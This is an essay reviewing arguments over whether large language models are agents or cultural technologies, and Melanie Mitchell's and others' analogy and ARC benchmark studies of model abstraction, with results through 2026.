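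Farrell and colleagues then argue that large models do not meet the psychological definition of an agent because they "simply sample and generate text and images". Their main evidence is that the models hallucinate, or state falsehoods fluently, which they attribute to the models having no conception of truth and falsity. This evidence is weak, since some people with brain injuries also produce false memories fluently and sincerely. The blicket studies of 2026 also count somewhat against the argument, because several models chose informative tests and gave up explanations that failed. Those studies did not test whether a model could devise its own goals.

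The last step is the claim that adding data and computing power will not turn large models into agents. Farrell and colleagues state this firmly but hardly argue for it. It follows from the previous step only if training on more text cannot produce the missing capacities.

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans accept that artificial agents are possible in principle. They mention robotics, where some systems try to find out the truth about the world, but they judged in early 2025 that all such systems were very far from human capacities. They think it reasonable to debate how to handle future agents, as long as nobody confuses that debate with one about large models. Keeping the two debates apart has become harder now that developers build AI agents around large models.

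### Writing a job-application letter

Farrell and colleagues illustrate their view with a job applicant who asks a chatbot for help with her application letter. On their account, the technology puts her in a relationship with thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers, and the workers who rated the model's answers, rather than with a single machine. Shalizi adds the people who wrote job-hunting handbooks.

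Researchers can partly measure this relationship. An influence function estimates how much the probability of an output would change if one training document had counted slightly more or less in training. A researcher with access to the model and its training text could use this to estimate which old letters and handbooks contributed most to a particular sentence in the new letter.

The applicant mostly gets a conventional form. Shalizi borrows a distinction from the historian Jacques Barzun between intelligence, which belongs to a living person and dies with them, and intellect, the intelligence a community has stored in shared forms such as the alphabet. The conventions of an application letter are intellect. Because of them, the writer does not have to invent a structure, and an employer with 200 letters to read knows where to look for the qualifications. Shalizi thinks large models have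 learned nearly all such formulas, and that if the models make people smarter, it will be by giving people access to the formulas of many traditions.

The letter also shows how information gets lost. Suppose the applicant once kept a warehouse running through a flood. The model has no information about this unless she mentions it, and even then it may reduce the story to a line about problem-solving skills, because such letters usually contain one. Farrell and colleagues suggest that this tendency towards typical content could make culture more uniform.

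The 2025 Science article also describes an economic conflict that is easy to miss in arguments about whether a chatbot thinks. Writers and publishers need each other, but each would profit from paying the other less. Earlier applicants whose letters a model learned from are in the writers' position, and they typically receive nothing when a company sells access to the model. The cultural technology framing is most useful here, and the conflict exists whether or not the model is an agent.

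If the applicant hands the whole job search to an AI agent, the agent looks for vacancies, sends letters, records the replies and changes its approach after several rejections. It still draws just as much on the work of earlier letter writers, so it is still a cultural technology. But it also acts on the labour market and adjusts to the results. The example supports the claim about where the system's material comes from well, but it gives no reason to think that a system built from other people's letters cannot also pursue a goal.

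### Herbert Simon and coarse-graining

In May 2026 Farrell and Shalizi developed the social half of the argument. They drew on Herbert Simon, a political scientist by training who became a founder of AI and a leading economist. Simon held that people can process only a limited amount of information, so they rely on institutions to do much of the processing for them. Farrell explains in *Understanding AI as a social technology* that Simon saw markets and bureaucracies as ways of processing information, and AI as another.

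Shalizi retells a story from Simon's memoirs. In January 1956 Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had written a program for proving theorems in logic, but their computer had not arrived. They gathered Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students, and gave each person a card with the instructions for one part of the program or the contents of one part of its memory. Each person only followed a card, but together they proved the theorems. Shalizi likes the story because it makes a social organisation and a computer program hard to tell apart. Less conveniently for him, it also suggests that a description of what the parts do may not reveal what the whole can do. The same caution applies to language models, which work by choosing one word after another.

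Farrell and Shalizi call the summaries that institutions produce "coarse-grainings", a term from physics. A coarse-graining gives many detailed states the same simplified description, so nobody can recover the details from it. For example, a gas can have the same temperature even when its molecules are moving in different ways.

People can profit from the details that a coarse-graining ignores. Farrell and Shalizi give the example of the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago, where merchants sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers did not have to inspect every load. The owners of the grain elevators bought from farmers, then mixed just enough good grain into poor grain for the mixture to qualify for a more profitable grade. The farmers felt robbed but found it hard to explain how, because the grading looked purely technical. Farrell and Shalizi expect AI to cause similar disputes,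 which may be even harder to put into words because nobody knows exactly which details a language model ignores.

Farrell and Shalizi are particularly critical of the idea that advanced AI could replace government officials and carry out a leader's orders exactly. Officials must often choose between aims that have no common measure. In the Depression, for instance, an American relief agency had to balance stimulating the economy against helping the unemployed immediately. Statistical models also become more accurate in common cases by becoming less accurate in rare ones, and may give no warning when a case is unlike any in their training data. Farrell and Shalizi expect benefits too. Language models are good at translating between bureaucratic jargons. This could help the branches of the American armed services, which sometimes fail to coordinate because they use different terms.

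One of the two asked someone close to DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project, whether firing large numbers of experts would endanger national security. The person replied that it didn't matter, because artificial general intelligence would arrive in 2026 and make most of the jobs unnecessary. This is only an anecdote, but it gives the risk claim some support, since the person seems to have dismissed a present danger because of a belief about future AI.

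Coarse-graining gives much less support to the claim that language models are not agents. Farrell and Shalizi note that macaques use signals of submission to keep a rough record of which monkey would beat which, so that none of them has to remember every fight. Macaques are agents by the definition in the *Science* article, and they depend on lossy summaries like everyone else, so the fact that a language model simplifies cannot show that it is not an agent. The analysis of bureaucracy doesn't depend on the agency claim, though. Farrell and Shalizi argue that even something close to artificial general intelligence would produce lossy summaries, so this part of their case should still hold if the models improve greatly.

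### Shalizi's card catalogue

In an April 2025 essay on feral library card catalogues, which expands on the *Science* article, Shalizi gives a stricter version of the agency claim and bases it on statistics. He starts from the idea that a model's reply is a sample of probable text. The sample is drawn from p(y | x), the model's estimate of the probability of each possible continuation y given the prompt x. The prompt only sets the condition x.

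For this reason, he denies that the models have goals even in the sense that a thermostat does, and he also denies that they reason or plan. When they appear to do any of these things, he attributes the appearance to "embers of autoregression", meaning traces of the process of predicting each word from the ones before it. He compares worrying that language models will grow into uncontrollable intelligences to having nightmares about card catalogues going feral.

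In a footnote, Shalizi jokes that a language model does have a goal, which is to forget the prompt and produce text from a fixed distribution forever. Mathematically, a language model is a Markov chain, a random process in which the next step depends only on the current state, here the most recent stretch of text. If such a chain runs long enough, its starting point usually stops affecting its output, and it settles into a fixed pattern of probabilities. Shalizi adds that this is not what people have in mind when they talk about goals, and he's right. A cup of coffee drifts towards room temperature without aiming at it, whereas a thermostat acts to correct departures from its set value.

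Some of Shalizi's argument only redescribes the system. A statistician could also treat a person's next remark as a sample from p(remark | conversation so far) without implying that the person has no beliefs. The argument therefore depends on which distribution the model has learned, which for a pretrained model is the distribution of human text. But people with beliefs and purposes wrote most of that text, and it is difficult to continue their writing well without keeping track of what they wanted; to continue a good planner's notes perfectly, for example, a model would have to write good plans.

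Shalizi answers that producing the text an agent would produce is not the same as being an agent. Similarly, an actor who plays a surgeon is not a surgeon. The comparison works because the actor cannot operate on anyone. If he repeatedly performed successful operations, calling it acting would no longer explain much.

Shalizi has continued to develop the idea. In the essay, he calls the models "a new form of information retrieval". *Aware of All Internet Traditions* (Shalizi, 2026) introduces a talk that grew out of the essay, subtitled "Generative AI as Information Retrieval and Synthesis". By adding "synthesis", he credits the models with combining information, which a catalogue does not do. Leif Weatherby, the organiser, had also suggested that Shalizi was trying to revive structuralism. Shalizi was considering the suggestion, which would take him some way from Gopnik's view.

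### From "trained to predict text" to "not an agent"

The inference that a system is not an agent because developers trained it to predict text depends on a further assumption, that training can produce only what its objective specifies. The blogger Scott Alexander attacked this assumption in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* in February 2026. Alexander also co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI escapes human control, so he has publicly taken the other side of the dispute.

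He argues that critics confuse several levels of explanation, and that humans have the same levels.

| Level | Humans | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Outer process | Evolution favours survival and reproduction | Companies design models for profit |
| Learning process | The brain learns to predict its next sensations | The model learns to predict the next token |
| Result | A model of the world and ordinary methods of thinking | Probably a model of the world as well |
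| Mechanism | Cells that track location, with activity that forms a doughnut-shaped pattern | Helical curves in a six-dimensional space |

Alexander thinks it is a mistake to assume that a language model answering a mathematical question must only be noticing which words often occur together. Evolution shaped the human brain by selecting for reproduction, but people doing arithmetic are thinking about steps such as carrying the one, not about reproduction. A monk can even use the same brain to take a vow of celibacy.

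The helical curves come from a study at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, of how the model predicts where a line of text will break. This requires tracking how many characters the current line contains and comparing that number with the usual line length. The researchers found that Claude represents these quantities as positions on curves and compares them by a kind of rotation. Even for this task, which is itself next-token prediction, training had produced a method of measuring and comparing.

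*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, an essay in the AI newsletter AGI Friday, makes a related point using a doctor's notes, which record that a bat farmer came in with a cough and then developed a fever. The doctor only had to write down what happened, but a model predicting the next line has to work out what will happen. A weak model can guess "fever" because the word often appears near "cough", but to keep improving, it eventually needs something like a theory of the disease. This is a problem for Farrell's view that language models deal in text rather than in the world it describes, because the text contains much evidence about that world.

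Both arguments succeed against the inference, but neither shows that language models are agents. Keeping count of characters requires no goal. The newsletter's argument shows that training on prediction puts no obvious limit on a model's abilities, but not how capable any actual model is. Alexander also relies on predictive coding, an influential but disputed theory of the brain, and even if it is correct, human prediction differs importantly from pretraining. When a child predicts that a cup will fall and then pushes it, the world responds, whereas the text in pretraining stays the same whatever the model predicts. Alexander allows that differences between the prediction tasks may matter, and for Gopnik this one is crucial. His reply therefore weakens Shalizi's statistical argument more than it weakens Gopnik's argument from contact with the world.

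### How reinforcement learning tilts the distribution

A simpler objection is that current models are no longer pure text predictors. Alexander's essay begins with the journalist Kelsey Piper's point that developers also use fine-tuning and human ratings. Her commenters replied that these were extra layers on a machine that basically still predicts text. The effect of these layers can be measured.

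In a standard form of reinforcement learning, developers reward good answers but also penalise the model for moving too far from its original distribution. If p(y) is the original probability of an answer y, r(y) is its reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is a new distribution q, where

q(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Tilting, as statisticians call it, multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the original model solves a problem 1% of the time, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The tilted model solves it about 2.7% of the time with a strong penalty (β = 1) and about 99.6% of the time with a weak one (β = 0.1). Actual training only approximates this ideal, but the example shows how much tilting can change the output.

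In the formula, tilting multiplies the original probabilities, so an answer with a probability of zero stays at zero. Gopnik's supporters can therefore say that reinforcement learning selects from possibilities that came from human text. But a model rarely gives any answer a probability of exactly zero, and an answer that it would have produced once in a million attempts is hardly something that people taught it to say. After the tilt with the weak penalty, what would earn the reward is a very good guide to the model's answer, while what a person would probably write is a poor one.

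Shalizi concedes part of this in another footnote. He writes that developers can deliberately have a model learn a different distribution from that of the training text, that reinforcement learning from human feedback does so "to some extent", and that he thinks the possibilities are "huge". His example is an image generator that a hobbyist trained almost entirely on the output of its own earlier versions, until it produced pictures of an invented world. He treats changing the distribution as an artistic and technical opportunity and does not discuss how it affects his claim about goals.

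Shalizi's examples of things with minimal goals include the thermostat and the lac operon repressor, part of a genetic switch that lets bacteria make the enzymes for digesting lactose when lactose is available. Natural selection produced the switch because of its results, and the switch responds to its surroundings. Reinforcement learning also selects an AI agent's behaviour for its results, and the agent responds to its surroundings too. If the bacterial switch has a goal, it is hard to see why the AI agent should not have one.

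Farrell and colleagues mention reinforcement learning mainly as further evidence of human input, since people provide the ratings. That is reasonable for human feedback, but much less so when automatic checks replace the ratings. They add that even the newest models that reason in steps regularly start from dialogue with a human user. This is true, but employees also often start a task after a conversation with a manager, and that doesn't show where their abilities came from or what they will do next.

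### Underwood's more hopeful reading

Ted Underwood accepts the label "cultural technology" but uses it for a different purpose. He had already disagreed with the "stochastic parrots" critics, who held that language models have no access to meaning. Underwood (2021) agreed that the models did not yet represent their own purposes or another speaker's state of mind, but argued that they do produce meaning, and that people need to understand how they do so to understand the risks.

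Four years later Underwood, in *A more interesting upside of AI*, observed that the term "cultural technology" tends to disappoint people who hoped for superhuman intelligence without reassuring people who worry about AI. He thinks the idea should be exciting. He cites the linguist Christopher Manning's view that humans are not vastly more intelligent than bonobos and owe most of their power to language. Writing then let people step back from language and build complicated structures with it, including the scientific paper. Underwood believes that language models will let people map and edit both texts and the habits of thought behind them. An early example he gives is Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude that kept returning to the Golden Gate Bridge, whatever the subject, after Anthropic strengthened one of its internal features.

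Underwood says he does not know whether larger models will reach general intelligence, and does not much care. His version of the framing therefore does not depend on a claim about where larger models are heading, so new results are less likely to undermine it. The framing also has a practical use in evaluating AI. Ratcliff, Robinson and colleagues (2026), who include Underwood, argue that current evaluation methods treat culture as a variable to measure, when it is fundamental to how these systems operate.

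By February 2026, Underwood was writing about AI agents on social media that keep notes between sessions. *The marionette theater of AI* describes them as making plans and deciding to remember people, although each depends on a human patron who pays for the computer and sets its policies. He compares them to puppets that sit on someone's lap, and leaves open whether they have inner lives. This is a considerable change from his earlier description of models as not yet representing their own purposes, but he kept the cultural view. Dependence on a patron is weak evidence against agency, since a court painter depends on a patron and still decides how to paint.

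### Whether a firm or a state is an agent

If nothing could be both a social technology and an agent, the *Science* article could establish that language models are not agents just by showing that they are social technologies. Firms and states are the obvious cases for testing whether something can be both, because Farrell and colleagues compare large models to bureaucracies and mention the legal personhood of companies when explaining how easily people mistake such systems for agents.

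A firm meets their definition of an agent fairly well. It perceives the world through sales figures and market research, acts by setting prices and launching products, and revises its view of customers when a product fails. It can also adopt new goals. Nokia, for example, began as a paper mill in 1865 and became the world's largest maker of mobile phones. A government that expects an invasion and moves its army to the border also meets most of the definition. A market fits it less well because nobody in it decides what the whole market should try to do.

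Farrell and colleagues could answer that a firm perceives and decides only because the people in it do. This is a serious reply, and it fits their view that social technologies would not work without human capacities, but it weakens their comparison. Living people keep a bureaucracy going and can refuse an order or notice an unusual case. The people who wrote a language model's training text are not there when it runs. If a firm gets its agency from its human members, a language model lacks that source of agency, but it also lacks the check those members provide on what the system does.

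Shalizi's earlier writing is less strict than his 2025 essay. In a 2010 passage quoted by Farrell, he attributed to markets and bureaucracies "an implacable drive" to expand and draw in more of the world. He said "drive" was the best word he could find, because "agenda" and "purpose" would be too human. So he accepted a middle category of systems that push steadily in one direction without wanting anything. AI agents might belong in it, and the comparison with bureaucracies gives no reason to exclude them.

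Underwood uses a different criterion, legal personhood. He argues that important decisions need people who can criticise one another independently, and that a system without separate legal personhood is a poor substitute for a human reviewer or manager, however intelligent it becomes. He doubts that societies will grant that status to something a user can copy with two keystrokes. On this view, whether a system is an agent in law depends on whether other people recognise it as one, not on what it can do. Companies are legal persons because statutes made them so, and an AI system could in principle outperform every human manager without becoming one.

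The comparison with firms and states also gives the risk claim less support than Farrell and colleagues suppose, because someone who fears losing control of AI could accept the comparison and be no less afraid. Farrell and colleagues expect it to turn attention away from machine takeover and towards the kinds of institutions that restrained earlier technologies, such as libel law, deposit insurance and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Those are good models for dealing with misinformation and concentrated power. But societies built several of them because markets had caused disasters that no one intended, and states, which are also social technologies, have fought wars that killed tens of millions of people. Farrell himself compares markets and bureaucracies to shoggoths, the servants in an H. P. Lovecraft story that rebel against their masters.

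## Melanie Mitchell's tests of abstraction and analogy

Melanie Mitchell starts from how language models perform on tests, while Farrell, Gopnik and their co-authors argue from what the models are and how developers make them. She has not concluded that the models are only tools. She argues that a high score on most tests does not show whether a system has grasped an idea or found an easier way to get the same answers. Since 2022 she and her colleagues have built tests to distinguish the two.

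### The dispute over "understanding"

Mitchell set out this position with David Krakauer, a colleague at the Santa Fe Institute, in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022). In a survey at the time, 480 language-processing researchers answered a question about whether, with enough data and computing power, a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. 51% thought it could and 49% did not.

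Those who credited the models with understanding pointed to their fluent text and benchmark scores. Their opponents replied that the models had learned the form of language without experiencing what it describes. A model can use the word "tickle", for example, but has never felt a tickle. Mitchell and Krakauer list Gopnik's argument about wrong categories on the opponents' side. They leave open whether it is a category error to say that a model understands anything, whereas Gopnik treats the question as settled.

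One of their examples shows why they distrust benchmark scores. In the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, the solver reads a short argument and picks which of two statements fits it. In one item, the argument is that felons should be able to vote, because a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The two statements are that grand theft auto is a felony and that it is not. BERT, an early Google language model, did nearly as well as people on the task. Other researchers then found that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped predict the right answer. When they changed the items so that these words no longer helped, BERT's score fell to about the level of random guessing.

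Machine-learning researchers call this shortcut learning. The test lacked construct validity for BERT because it did not measure the ability to follow an argument. It may still have been a fair test of people, who are unlikely to notice how often "not" appears in the right answers. Mitchell and Krakauer expect the problem to get worse as models grow, since a very large model can pick up correlations too subtle for anyone to find and remove.

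Mitchell and Krakauer think human understanding works differently, because people form concepts, which are compact mental models of what causes what, and need little data to do it. Astronomy developed similar models when Kepler replaced Ptolemy's many circles with ellipses and Newton then explained the ellipses by gravity. But they also ask whether a huge system of correlations might one day do everything that understanding does for a person, and whether it would then still make sense to call the correlations shortcuts. They leave this open and allow that such a system could have a new, nonhuman form of understanding.

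### The same problem in two alphabets

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed letter-string analogies as a simple way to study how people see similarities, and Mitchell worked with him on programs that solve them. In a typical problem, the solver is told that a b c d changes to a b c e and must work out what i j k l should change to. Most people answer i j k m, because the last letter in the example moved one place along the alphabet.

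A model might answer this correctly just because text on the internet contains many runs of letters in alphabetical order. To check, researchers invent an alphabet, show it to the solver, and set the same kind of problem in it. One such alphabet begins x y l k w b f z t n and later contains the run q a h v g m.

Suppose q a h v changes to q a h g. What should k w b f change to? In this alphabet, g comes after v, so the last letter has again moved forward one place. The letter after f is z, so the answer is k w b z. A solver who falls back on the ordinary alphabet may answer k w b g.

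Researchers call this a counterfactual task, because it changes a familiar fact and keeps the reasoning the same. Someone who has grasped the idea of "the next one along" should do about as well in either alphabet. (McCoy and colleagues have used ciphers in a similar way.)

The argument over these problems began with Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave four kinds of analogy problem to students at the University of California, Los Angeles, and to text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3. The same model did worst on the tool problems of Yiu and colleagues, but it did very well here. On letter strings, its odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times those of the 57 students. If the students had solved half of the problems, that ratio would put GPT-3 at about 64%. GPT-3 also tended to struggle with the same types of problem as the students.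 Webb and colleagues concluded that the model had acquired an emergent ability to reason by analogy, without any direct training for it.

They had also devised a new task, the digit matrix, so that the model could not have seen the problems before. Each problem is a three-by-three table of numbers with the last cell blank. If the first row is 2 3 4, the second is 3 4 5, and the third starts with 4 5, the missing number is 6. GPT-3 again did better than the average student, though the best student got everything right.

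In an early challenge, Hodel and West's *Response* (2023) reported that GPT-3 failed at simple variants of the letter-string problems, although people still did well on them. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) then ran a much larger comparison in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They made 28 alphabets in which two to 20 letters had changed places, and others made entirely of symbols. They tested 263 people recruited online and three OpenAI models.

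On the simplest problems, people averaged 75% across all the alphabets, compared with 49% for GPT-3, 35% for GPT-3.5 and 45% for GPT-4. Human accuracy stayed roughly level as the alphabets got stranger, while the models' accuracy dropped. The contrast was weaker on harder problems, such as those that also require a step from single letters to pairs of letters. On problems with one such extra step, people scored 36% and GPT-4 scored 27%.

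Lewis and Mitchell also changed the digit matrices in two ways. In one version the blank could be in any cell, and in another they replaced the digits with symbols.

| Solver | Original matrices | Blank in any cell | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |

The middle column is evidence against the claim that these models reasoned about the matrix as people do. A likely explanation is that the answer comes last in the original version, so a model only has to continue the pattern, whereas a blank in the middle requires it to use what comes on both sides. The last column is evidence for the claim. Unfamiliar symbols made almost no difference, so what the models had learned about these patterns did not depend on the digits themselves.

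### Counting as an explanation

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) had already replied to Hodel and West and to an earlier version of Mitchell's study. They argue that the shuffled alphabet tests two abilities at once, because a solver has to see the analogy and also find the position of each letter in an unfamiliar list. Language models were known to count badly, so on their argument, a model's failure on the test does not show that it cannot reason by analogy.

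They tested this with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run short programs. It usually used them for counting without being told to, looking up each letter's position and then working out the rule from the positions. In one problem, q a h v changed to q a h m. GPT-4's program found that the last letter had moved from position 15 to position 17, so GPT-4 moved the last letter of k w b f two places along, which gave k w b t.

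With this aid, GPT-4 solved 70 of 120 problems, or 58%. Webb and colleagues found no significant difference between this score and that of the 196 people they tested, but GPT-4 did significantly worse without the aid. The margin of error on 120 problems is about nine percentage points, so GPT-4 may have roughly matched people, but the result does not establish that it did. GPT-4 did about equally well with a second invented alphabet, so it is unlikely to have memorised the published problems.

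The reply explains a good part of the failure on letter strings, but probably not all of it. Lewis and Mitchell had asked their models which letter comes before or after a given one in the invented alphabets, and the models were mostly right. A solver needs to know little else about the alphabet when the last letter moves by one place. Difficulty with counting also seems a poor explanation for the errors on the matrices. GPT-4 correctly located the blank in all nine positions that Lewis and Mitchell tried, yet its accuracy fell by 33 points when the blank moved.

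Neither side tested the reasoning models that OpenAI began releasing in late 2024, which work in intermediate steps, as DeepSeek-R1 does. Those models changed the results on the other kind of test Mitchell's group uses.

### Grid puzzles

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, now also called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to remove the highest and lowest objects. An answer counts only if every cell is right. Chollet wanted the puzzles to require only what he regards as basic human knowledge, such as what an object is, how to count and what "inside" means.

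Mitchell's group thought ARC might be too hard to be informative. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev and colleagues, 2023) introduced *ConceptARC*, a set of easier puzzles organised around 16 concepts such as "above and below" and "same and different". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, making 480 grids in all. Because the same concept appears in many forms, a solver that has learned only one trick should fail on some of them. People got 73% of the grids right at the first attempt. The language models of 2023 did much worse, and Moskvichev and colleagues wrote that AI had not yet achieved the flexibility the puzzles require.

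The best program in the 2024 ARC competition solved about 54% of the puzzles in a hidden test set. Soon afterwards, Chollet and his colleagues tried a preliminary version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on a different set of 100 puzzles. It solved 76% at a low setting and 88% at a high one, which Chollet called a genuine breakthrough. Whether o3 had reached human level depended a good deal on which people it was compared with. People recruited for one large study averaged 64% on a somewhat easier set, while according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tested the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

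### Right answers from unintended rules

Mitchell's group responded by asking how the models got their answers. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave the ConceptARC puzzles to o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each model had to produce the final grid and state its rule in words. The researchers then classified each rule by hand as intended (it used the concept the designer had in mind), unintended (it fitted all the examples in some other way) or incorrect (it did not fit the examples).

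The difference is easiest to see in a puzzle whose answer is the colour in the middle of a row. The models usually received the grids as numbers, with each number standing for a colour. If the example rows are 2 5 8, with the answer 5, and 1 4 9, with the answer 4, then "take the middle one" and "take the second smallest number" both fit. The two rules also give the same answer for the test row 3 6 7, but for 6 3 8 the first gives 3 and the second gives 6. Claude stated a rule much like the second one for a real puzzle of this type, and its answer happened to be right. But the numbers are arbitrary labels, so their order has no meaning in the puzzle.

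The table gives the results for models that received the puzzles as text and could run programs. The last column is accuracy multiplied by the share of correct answers that came with an intended rule.

| Solver | Right grids | Of these, intended rule | Unintended or incorrect rule | Right grid and intended rule, of all grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 27.2% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 27.6% | 44% |
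| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 18.6% | 44% |
| People | 73.0% | 74.0% | 7.3% | at least 54% |

The human figures in the second and third columns don't add up to 100% because nearly a fifth of the people's rules were missing or too unclear to classify. If those rules were like the rest, the human figure in the last column would be about 67% instead of 54%. So people probably did better than o3 by the stricter standard, though not by a huge margin. The study still supports its main point, because accuracy scores alone would put o3 slightly ahead.

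There are several reasons for caution. People saw coloured pictures, so they could not have ranked the colour codes, and nobody has tested people on the numerical version. A model's stated rule might not be what produced its answer, although the grid matched the rule in over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked. The rules also varied between runs. When the researchers ran 48 of the test grids three times, the classification of a model's rule stayed the same in only slightly more than half of the cases.

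The results with pictures are less well known and favour the models. When o3 was given images instead of numbers, it got only 29% of the grids right, even with the help of programs, but it stated the intended rule for 40% of them. It often found the rule and then failed to draw the answer, so accuracy understated its ability in this setting.

In a preliminary follow-up, the group replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "&" and "@" and tested a later model, GPT-5.2. Its score on ARC-AGI-1 fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. The drops suggest that the model had adapted to the standard number format, probably because its training included ARC puzzles. Still, it kept most of its ability when the format changed, while BERT had lost all its ability.

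### ARC scores in 2026

ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the competition, has released harder versions as models caught up. ARC-AGI-2 uses the same format with more difficult rules. ARC-AGI-3, which Chollet (2026) describes, is a set of small games without instructions. The player must explore, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal and reach it.

| Version | People | Earlier AI score | High AI score in 2026 |
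|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 97% and 98% (two testers) | 88% (o3 preview, late 2024) | 97.5% (Claude Opus 5, July) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | at least two people solved every puzzle | 37.6% (Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025) | 90.4% (Claude Opus 5, July) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 100% of games solvable | below 1% (March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September) |

The scores for Claude Opus 5 come from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize's 2025 results show how recent the progress on ARC-AGI-2 is. Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was even faster. In the spring of 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

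GPT-6 Astra has two scores because ARC Prize tested it in two ways. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, it also keeps its hidden reasoning between moves, and the software condenses older material when the record gets too long. Some of the earlier low scores may therefore have understated what models could do. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8% in the official set-up, which discarded its reasoning after each action. This resembles Webb's objection about counting, because a person who forgot their own thoughts after every move would also play badly.

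ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model wrote itself notes in a compact code that recorded where things were, how they affected one another and which moves to make next. In the set-up that kept its reasoning, the model needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after models learned to finish the games, because the number of actions shows how much experience a player needs in order to learn. ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of general intelligence, since the games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite goals.

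### Five more uses of the same rule

Mitchell's group did not simply move on to harder puzzles. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, went back to the first version of ARC and asked whether a model that solves a puzzle can also use the rule in other ways. They set five further tasks for each of 400 puzzles:

- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge which of five new examples follow it
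- make up a new example
- repair a faulty example
- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid

The three proprietary models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, got between 84% and 89% of the original answers right. These three and two open models each passed all five further tasks on between 21% and 58% of the puzzles. On 50 new puzzles that the group made by hand, that rate was between 1% and 8%.

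Part of the drop would occur even if a model's errors were independent. A model that passed each task 85% of the time would then pass all five only 0.85⁵ ≈ 44% of the time. Beger and colleagues report this kind of baseline next to their results. They also found that models often contradicted a rule that they had correctly written as a program, but each task began afresh, so the model had to work out the rule again without its program. Results also varied between identical runs. GPT-5.4 passed all five tasks on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 of those puzzles were the same. Some of what looks like a missing concept may therefore be unreliability. The group also ran most of the models at low reasoning settings to save money.

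More seriously, nobody gave the five tasks to a sample of people. For the new puzzles, two or three members of the team tried to produce the ordinary answer, and the group kept a puzzle if at least one of them succeeded. It is reasonable to expect a person who understands a rule to recognise examples of it, but less obvious that most people could write a correct Python program or get all five tasks right on the same puzzle.

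*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) has a similar problem. The team, which includes two of Mitchell's collaborators, generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best open model they tried, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right but all ten right on only 23% of the puzzles. They take this as a sign that models do not apply rules consistently. But a person who got each grid right 73% of the time, as in the original ConceptARC study, would get all ten right on only about 4% of puzzles if the errors were independent. Real human errors would probably cluster, so the true figure should be higher, but no one has measured it. By the same calculation, Qwen would get all ten right on about 1% of puzzles. Its 23% suggests that it applied the rule reliably on some puzzles but not on others.

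Mondorf and colleagues also examined the model's internal activity, as Mitchell and Krakauer had said researchers would need to do. They recorded this activity just after the model had read the examples for each puzzle, then compared puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, with puzzles that required a different one. In the layer where the effect was strongest, activity was more alike for the same operation 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was still 72% when they compared only puzzles that looked alike. So the model seems to represent "move it" or "recolour it" as something many puzzles share, but the researchers have not yet shown that it uses these representations to find its answers.

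### When a stricter test is fair

Any finite set of examples fits more than one rule, so a solver who picks an unexpected one has not necessarily reasoned badly. One of Webb's letter-string problems changes x k l y w to x y l k w. The intended rule is to sort the letters by the invented alphabet, but swapping the second and fourth letters also works. In that study, 23 of GPT-4's 50 errors (46%) followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 39% of people's errors in Mitchell's own data. It would be odd to conclude from these errors that the model lacks abstraction, since a similar share of people's errors are of the same kind.

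Finding that a system reached the right answer by the wrong rule matters when the rule changes how the system will behave on other problems. BERT is a clear case, since its score collapsed once the misleading words were removed. Ranking colours by their code numbers is another, because the rule will fail if the colours are numbered differently. The finding is much weaker if the only problem with the rule is that a person would have phrased it differently.

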